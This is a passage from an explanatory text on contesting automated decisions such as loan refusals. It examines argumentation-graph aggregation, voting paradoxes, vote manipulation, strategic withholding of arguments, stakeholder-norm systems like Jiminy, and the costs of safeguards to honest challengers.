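The people affected are best placed to know their own circumstances. Behm had job reports showing that his disorder had not harmed his work, and no developer would have known to look for them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* also argues that contestation is valuable because it restores some of the agency people lose to automated decisions. Relying only on independent safety testing, as some critics of a right to explanation prefer, would take that agency away.

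But applicants may know a fact without knowing that it matters. The paper compares them to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows everything about their own habits but can't tell the doctor which one is relevant. Behm knew his diagnosis but may not have realised that it mattered for a personality test. The paper proposes a case worker with legal, statistical and subject knowledge, who could suggest what to ask the model. That would cost money, and without such help the people who benefit most from learning how a model works may be those already well placed to exploit it. Another objection to letting applicants revise shared rules is that knowing their own case well doesn't tell them about anybody else's.

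Experts can judge what a revision would do across many cases. Showing that a model is reliable takes statistical and computational skill that ordinary applicants can't be expected to have. The paper compares this to public trust in science, where laypeople rely on institutions to make sure that competent people have done the checking.

A reliable model can still be wrong about a particular person. If it is right 95% of the time, it is wrong about one person in twenty, and its overall record does not show whether Yaojun is one of them. Expertise also does not settle disputes about values. A statistician can estimate how much an exception for parental leave would cost the bank, but has no special authority on whether the bank should bear that cost.

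In principle, accountable institutions can settle such questions legitimately. A bank answers to its regulator, a public agency answers to voters, and either can apply one policy to everyone. The paper cites the philosopher Reuben Binns, who argues that institutions should justify their rules by common principles rather than by controversial claims that citizens could reasonably reject. An institution can also take on an obligation to amend a system.

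However, the disputed decision is usually the institution's own. Admitting an error can reduce public trust in the institution or expose it to liability, so it may prefer to hide the error, and accountability to a regulator helps only if the regulator finds out about it. The institution can also refuse to disclose how its model works by claiming this as a business secret.

These objections are much stronger reasons against giving all four powers to one party than against giving any particular party a role. Jo's knowledge is a reason to let Jo start a challenge and supply the grounds. An officer who had no part in the refusal can judge the letter. The bank can then propose a new rule, have experts test it on other cases, and publish its reasons so that the regulator and later applicants can object. A film recommender doesn't need these steps and can just give users a slider.

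### Whether being able to appeal makes decisions seem fairer

Leofante and colleagues cite *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, by Yurrita and colleagues (2023), as evidence that contestability can affect how fair people think an AI system is. Yurrita and colleagues gave 267 participants a loan approval scenario and varied whether the process included explanations, human oversight and a way to contest the decision. Contestability improved participants' view of the procedure, and explanations improved their view of the information they received. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference.

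That last result is awkward for Article 22(3), which offers human intervention and the right to contest together. Participants seem to have cared more about being able to object than about having a human involved. However, they were judging a scenario, and people who really need the money might feel differently.

In an earlier experiment, *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several ways to appeal a social media platform's decision to remove content. Compared with having no appeal, none of them improved participants' views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness, or their sense of control.

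The participants' appeals suggest one explanation. Many disputed the decision itself, but others objected to the platform's inconsistency, its use of automation, or the whole aim of moderating content. An appeal process that can only restore a post cannot address these broader objections. The equivalent in the loan case is someone who objects to the bank's policy but may contest only a single refusal.

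The two experiments differ in setting and design, so they don't show that lenders' appeals work and platforms' appeals fail. Both also measured opinions, which can improve even when people have no influence over the outcome, as the police experiments showed. Conversely, an appeal process could correct many mistakes but leave unsuccessful applicants as unhappy as before. To find out whether its process works, a bank would need to know how many wrongful refusals the process reverses and how many wrongly refused applicants never appeal.

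## Conflicting and strategic challengers

Suppose a parents' association and a savers' association may both propose changes to the graph that the bank uses for all its customers. They agree that *b* (career breaks) attacks *a* (the argument for a loan) and that *c* (the breaks were parental leave) should be added. The parents want *c* to attack *b*, because leave excuses the breaks. The savers want *b* to attack *c*, because anyone with a gap in their record has a motive to call it leave. For an applicant like Jo, the parents' graph has the grounded extension {a, c} and the savers' graph has {b}.

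The bank could merge the two graphs and evaluate the result. If it keeps every attack that either side proposes, *b* and *c* attack each other, the grounded extension is empty, and Jo gets no loan. If it keeps only the attacks that both sides propose, the grounded extension is {b, c}, so the bank accepts that Jo was on leave but still refuses the loan. The savers get the refusal they want either way, because Jo can get the loan only if *b* is defeated.

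The bank could instead evaluate each graph separately and combine the verdicts. Here that gives one approval and one refusal, so the bank would need a tie-break. Or it could keep both graphs and let each applicant choose one. That suits film recommendations, but at a bank every applicant with a career break would choose the parents' graph, so the savers' graph would never apply to the loans that worry the savers.

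### How majority voting goes wrong

A third party would break the tie, but a majority can contradict itself. Suppose Jo's file also contains *d* (low income), which attacks *a*, and *e* (a recent pay rise). *d* and *e* attack each other, as do *b* and *c*. Three bank officers read this file, and each reaches a coherent view:

| | Career breaks (*b*) | Low income (*d*) | Loan (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
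| Officer 1 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Officer 2 | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Officer 3 | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Majority | rejects | rejects | rejects |

The majority rejects both objections and still refuses the loan, so the bank cannot give Jo a reason that most of its officers accept. Awad, Booth and colleagues (2014), in *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation*, call an evaluation rational only if every rejected argument has an accepted attacker. They show that voting on arguments one at a time does not guarantee this. Whoever chooses what the officers vote on therefore determines the outcome, because Jo would get the loan if they voted only on the objections and the bank derived the verdict from the graph, but would be refused if they voted only on the verdict.

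Voting on attacks can overturn a verdict that everyone wants. Suppose three groups would all lend to Jo despite the career breaks, but for different reasons. One thinks the objection is answered by parental leave, another by Jo's training, and the third by Jo's savings. All three draw the attack from *b* to *a*, but each draws a different attack on *b*. A majority vote keeps the attack on *a* and drops all three replies, so the loan would be refused under the merged graph even though every group would grant it.

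Chen and Endriss (2017), in *Preservation of Semantic Properties during the Aggregation of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, prove that no simple voting rule avoids this problem. They consider rules that meet four conditions:

- the rule keeps any attack that every party proposes;
- it adds no attack that nobody proposes;
- it treats all attacks alike;
- it decides on each attack by looking only at who proposes it.

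If such a rule must also accept any argument that every party accepts, and there are four or more arguments, the only rule left is a dictatorship, which copies one party's graph. Keeping every attack that anyone proposes would get Jo's loan approved in this example, but would also let a single hostile party block any loan by proposing a new attack on *a*.

A majority vote can also create a cycle. Suppose the employer's letter, the payroll record and the benefits office give three different dates for the end of Jo's leave, and each officer adds attacks from the sources they trust more to the sources they trust less.

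| | Most trusted | Second | Least trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer 1 | letter | payroll | benefits office |
| Officer 2 | payroll | benefits office | letter |
| Officer 3 | benefits office | letter | payroll |

Each officer has a definite answer. But two of the three think the letter defeats the payroll record, two think the payroll record defeats the benefits office, and two think the benefits office defeats the letter. The majority graph accepts no date under grounded or preferred semantics and has no stable extension. Chen and Endriss give an example with the same kind of cycle and relate it to the Condorcet paradox, in which majority preferences among three candidates form a cycle. They prove that if there are at least as many arguments as parties, a rule that meets the last two conditions can prevent cycles only by giving some party a veto over attacks.

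A bank could drop the fourth condition and look for the result closest overall to what the parties submitted. Chen and Endriss note that such methods can guarantee a coherent outcome but in general take too much computation. A close compromise may also satisfy none of the parties. Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2014), in *The Complexity of Repairing, Adjusting, and Aggregating of Extensions in Abstract Argumentation*, study the search for a third extension that is closer to each of two given extensions than those two are to each other. If *b* and *c* attack each other, {b} and {a, c} differ on three arguments. The admissible set {c} differs from {b} on two and from {a, c} on one, so it counts as a compromise. It accepts Jo's excuse without accepting the loan, which neither association wanted.

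### Letting votes set the strengths

Online debates often let people vote on arguments as well as reply to them. *Social Argumentation Systems* (Bikakis, Flouris and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that compute an argument's strength from its votes and the strength of the replies. In a simple version, an argument's base score is the share of votes in its favour, and a formula such as DF-QuAD then adjusts it based on the replies.

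Suppose the bank opens its lending policy to a vote of this kind, with *a* fixed at a base score of 0.5. Ten people have voted on *b*, eight in favour, and ten on *c*, six in favour. Then a group organises thirty more votes.

| Extra votes | Base score of *b* | Base score of *c* | Strength of *a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
| 30 for *c* | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| 30 against *b* | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
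| 30 against *c* | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.16 |

The group does not have to supply any new arguments. Thirty votes have such a large effect because few people had voted. If 600 of 1,000 voters had favoured *c*, thirty more votes would have left *a* at about 0.34. Specialised arguments attract few voters, so they are the easiest to manipulate.

Allowing one vote per verified customer would stop one person from voting thirty times, but it would not stop thirty customers from voting as a group. It is not clear that the bank should want to stop them, since organising support is a normal part of politics. A bigger problem would be using votes to decide whether Jo took parental leave, because votes are evidence only of how much customers think career breaks should matter. Even on that policy question, an honest majority that has never needed parental leave could vote down the excuse. Bikakis and colleagues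 note that some systems rate an argument's relevance or quality separately from its acceptance, so a bank could let customers vote on relevance and use documents to establish the facts.

### Jiminy and the priority of stakeholders

*Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2018) proposes Jiminy, a design for settling disputes among stakeholders in autonomous systems such as smart homes. Each stakeholder supplies norms, and the system builds arguments from them. The design does not use a vote or a fixed ranking in which, say, the law always comes before the user.

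In their example, a smart home detects a teenager smoking marijuana where that is illegal. The family's norms favour telling the parents and not the police, the manufacturer's favour protecting its customers' privacy, and the law's favour calling the police. The resulting graph has two preferred extensions, one for calling the police and one against. The system chooses between them with a ranking of values that puts legality first, so the home calls the police. The researchers assume this ranking and leave open where it should come from.

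Liao, Pardo and colleagues (2023), in *The Jiminy Advisor*, replace the ranking of values with a procedure that uses priorities only as a last resort. Their main example is a smart speaker, made by a company registered in Norway, that records its users and overhears a grave threat to society. The law's norms require the speaker to obey the law. The user's norms call for protecting privacy and reporting such threats, but privacy defeats reporting. The manufacturer's norms say that the speaker should collect data without permission when it detects a threat.

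| What the system considers | Recommendations that remain |
|---|---|
| Each stakeholder alone | obey the law (law); protect privacy (user); collect data without permission (manufacturer) |
| All their arguments together | collect data and report the threat; *or* protect privacy |
| All their norms together | obey the law, report the threat and follow the GDPR; *or* collect data and report the threat; *or* follow the GDPR and protect privacy |
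| The same, with priority rules | obey the law, report the threat and follow the GDPR |

Pooling the norms allows the system to build arguments that no stakeholder could build alone. Under the manufacturer's norms, registration in Norway counts as doing business there, and under the law's norms, businesses there must follow the GDPR. Combining these norms produces a new argument, which makes the disagreement worse in this case. In a variant where the law permits the company not to protect privacy, pooling leaves a single recommendation, so the system needs no priorities.

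The priority rules depend on the situation. The law takes priority over the manufacturer when a device collects user data, and over the user when there is a threat. If there is no threat, the user takes priority over the law. The example involves a threat, so the law's argument defeats the user's argument for privacy. This reinstates the user's argument for reporting the threat, which the privacy argument had defeated.

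Liao, Pardo and colleagues again assume that someone has supplied these rules. They also require the argument for a priority to be acceptable before the system applies any priorities. This is meant to stop stakeholders from promoting themselves, for instance by declaring an emergency in which they would take charge. A bank could use a similar priority rule, such as "equality law comes before lending policy when a break was parental leave". That would settle the dispute between the two associations, but it would give them a reason to fight over who writes the priority rules.

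The 2018 paper also warns that a stakeholder who submits norms last, after seeing everyone else's, may gain an unfair advantage. The same could happen at the bank if the savers could read the parents' proposal before writing their own. Collecting both proposals before publishing either would prevent this.

### Withholding a true argument

A party can also gain by withholding arguments. Governatori, Maher and Olivieri (2021), in *Strategic Argumentation*, study disputes in which two parties take turns disclosing arguments and neither knows what the other is holding back. In their opening example, an investigator finds a murder suspect's ID card near the scene. The suspect says the card was stolen and later, in answer to another accusation, claims to have been at a facility at the time. Entering the facility requires an ID card, so the alibi undermines the theft story.

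Honest people can face a similar choice. Take the earlier dispute about the employer's records, without the career breaks, and suppose that Jo cites the pay rise (*e*) against the objection about low income (*d*). Jo gets the loan only by not mentioning that the records are unreliable (*f*), which is true and would have helped the bank. A preview of each argument's effect, meant to stop Jo from losing the loan by accident, would also show Jo which arguments to hide. The bank can withhold arguments too, for example by not mentioning a record that confirms Jo's parental leave. This is harder to excuse, because Jo cannot search the bank's files and may never find out.

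Saying more is sometimes the better strategy. In another example from Governatori and colleagues, a party fails if it plays one of its two rules but wins if it plays both, because the second rule blocks a premise the opponent needs.

### When honesty is the best strategy

In 2008, Iyad Rahwan and Kate Larson asked when the rules of a dispute remove the incentive to hide arguments. They used mechanism design, the study of rules under which self-interested people do best by telling the truth. In their model, each party submits some or all of its arguments, and the system computes the grounded extension of everything submitted. Each party wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible. They proved that if no party holds an argument that directly or indirectly attacks another of its own, hiding arguments never helps a party, whatever the others submit.

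This fits Cayrol and colleagues' result that, under grounded semantics, a new argument can dislodge an accepted one only by attacking it directly or indirectly. Suppose Jo hides some arguments and then adds them back one at a time. If none of Jo's arguments attacks another directly or indirectly, adding one back cannot dislodge any of the others. The same reasoning applies if Jo cares only about *a*.

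The pay rise example breaks this condition because *f* attacks *e* directly and *a* along a path of three attacks. Only one of Jo's three arguments is accepted if Jo discloses them all, but two are accepted if Jo hides *f*.

The condition is hard to check because the path can include the other side's arguments. If *e* had come from the bank's file, Jo would hold only *a* and *f*, which look unrelated, but *f* would still indirectly attack *a*. The theorem also assumes that parties can hide arguments but not invent them. If Jo could invent a period of parental leave and have the system believe it, honesty would no longer be the best strategy. Finally, the theorem assumes that parties don't mind disclosing their arguments, but an applicant whose career break was due to an illness may prefer losing the loan to telling the bank about the illness.

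### Whether difficulty protects against manipulation

*Strategic Argumentation is NP-Complete* (2013) proves that deciding which private rules to play at a given move is NP-complete, even when checking what the rules imply takes only polynomial time. Governatori and colleagues consider whether such computational difficulty could discourage corruption.

The difficulty of working out which arguments to submit gives the bank little protection against someone like Jo, because a person with ten private arguments has only 1,024 combinations to try. Hiding one damaging document requires no search. The difficulty also affects honest people, who have to make the same choice. A bank with good software will cope with it better than an applicant without any.

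Not knowing the other side's arguments is a better deterrent. If Jo hides *f*, the bank might reveal that it already knew about the unreliable records, which would make Jo look dishonest. Spying removes this uncertainty. If both sides' arguments are common knowledge, as the 2013 paper points out, each can work out the result and the game takes a single move. A bank that hosts the tool in which Jo drafts and tests arguments could see them all before replying, so it should keep the drafts away from the staff and software that prepare its case.

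Governatori and colleagues also discuss collusion, in which someone acting for one side secretly helps the other. In the murder example, the suspect could bribe the investigator to leave out the accusation that prompts the alibi, and the lie about the stolen card would then go undetected. Similarly, a bank might persuade the parents' representative to leave out the association's best argument. Governatori and colleagues examine standards and audits as remedies. An auditor could compare the representative's arguments with what the members had supplied, but only if the members kept a copy.

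### Safeguards and what they cost honest people

The bank could require evidence for factual claims, log who proposed and approved each change, and review every change to the shared graph before it takes effect. These safeguards prevent different problems, but none of them would reveal an argument that a party has never disclosed.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What still gets through | Cost to honest challengers |
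|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for factual claims | inventing facts | forged or selective documents | people without documents lose |
| A log of sources and approvals | repeated votes, hidden edits | coordination outside the system | less privacy |
| Review of shared changes | one party rewriting the policy | a biased or careless reviewer | delay |

An evidence requirement can exclude more honest people than dishonest ones. Suppose 1,000 applicants challenge a bank's refusals and 50 of them have invented their excuses. If the requirement stops 80% of the invented excuses, it blocks 40 dishonest applicants. If 10% of the 950 honest applicants cannot get the required document, it also blocks 95 of them. The bank could block fewer honest applicants by accepting several kinds of evidence and requesting records itself when the applicant agrees.

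A log is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the bank discovers that a letter was forged, it can use the log to find every argument that relied on the letter and recompute the verdicts. It can also see that thirty votes came from one office within a minute. But the log would include Jo's reason for taking leave, and some people will drop a good challenge if strangers might read their reasons. The bank can keep names and documents out of the public version and let only an auditor connect them to the changes.

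Review matters most when the parties conflict, because a merged graph can produce a result that none of them proposed. The reviewer should belong to neither association, and should show both of them the merged graph's results on some test cases before the bank adopts the graph.

Delay during a review harms people who apply before it ends. If the policy wrongly refuses twenty parents a month and the review takes three months, sixty parents are wrongly refused, and most will never hear that the policy changed. The bank can avoid much of this harm by marking each refusal that depends on the disputed attack and, if the policy changes, reopening those cases without waiting for applicants to complain.
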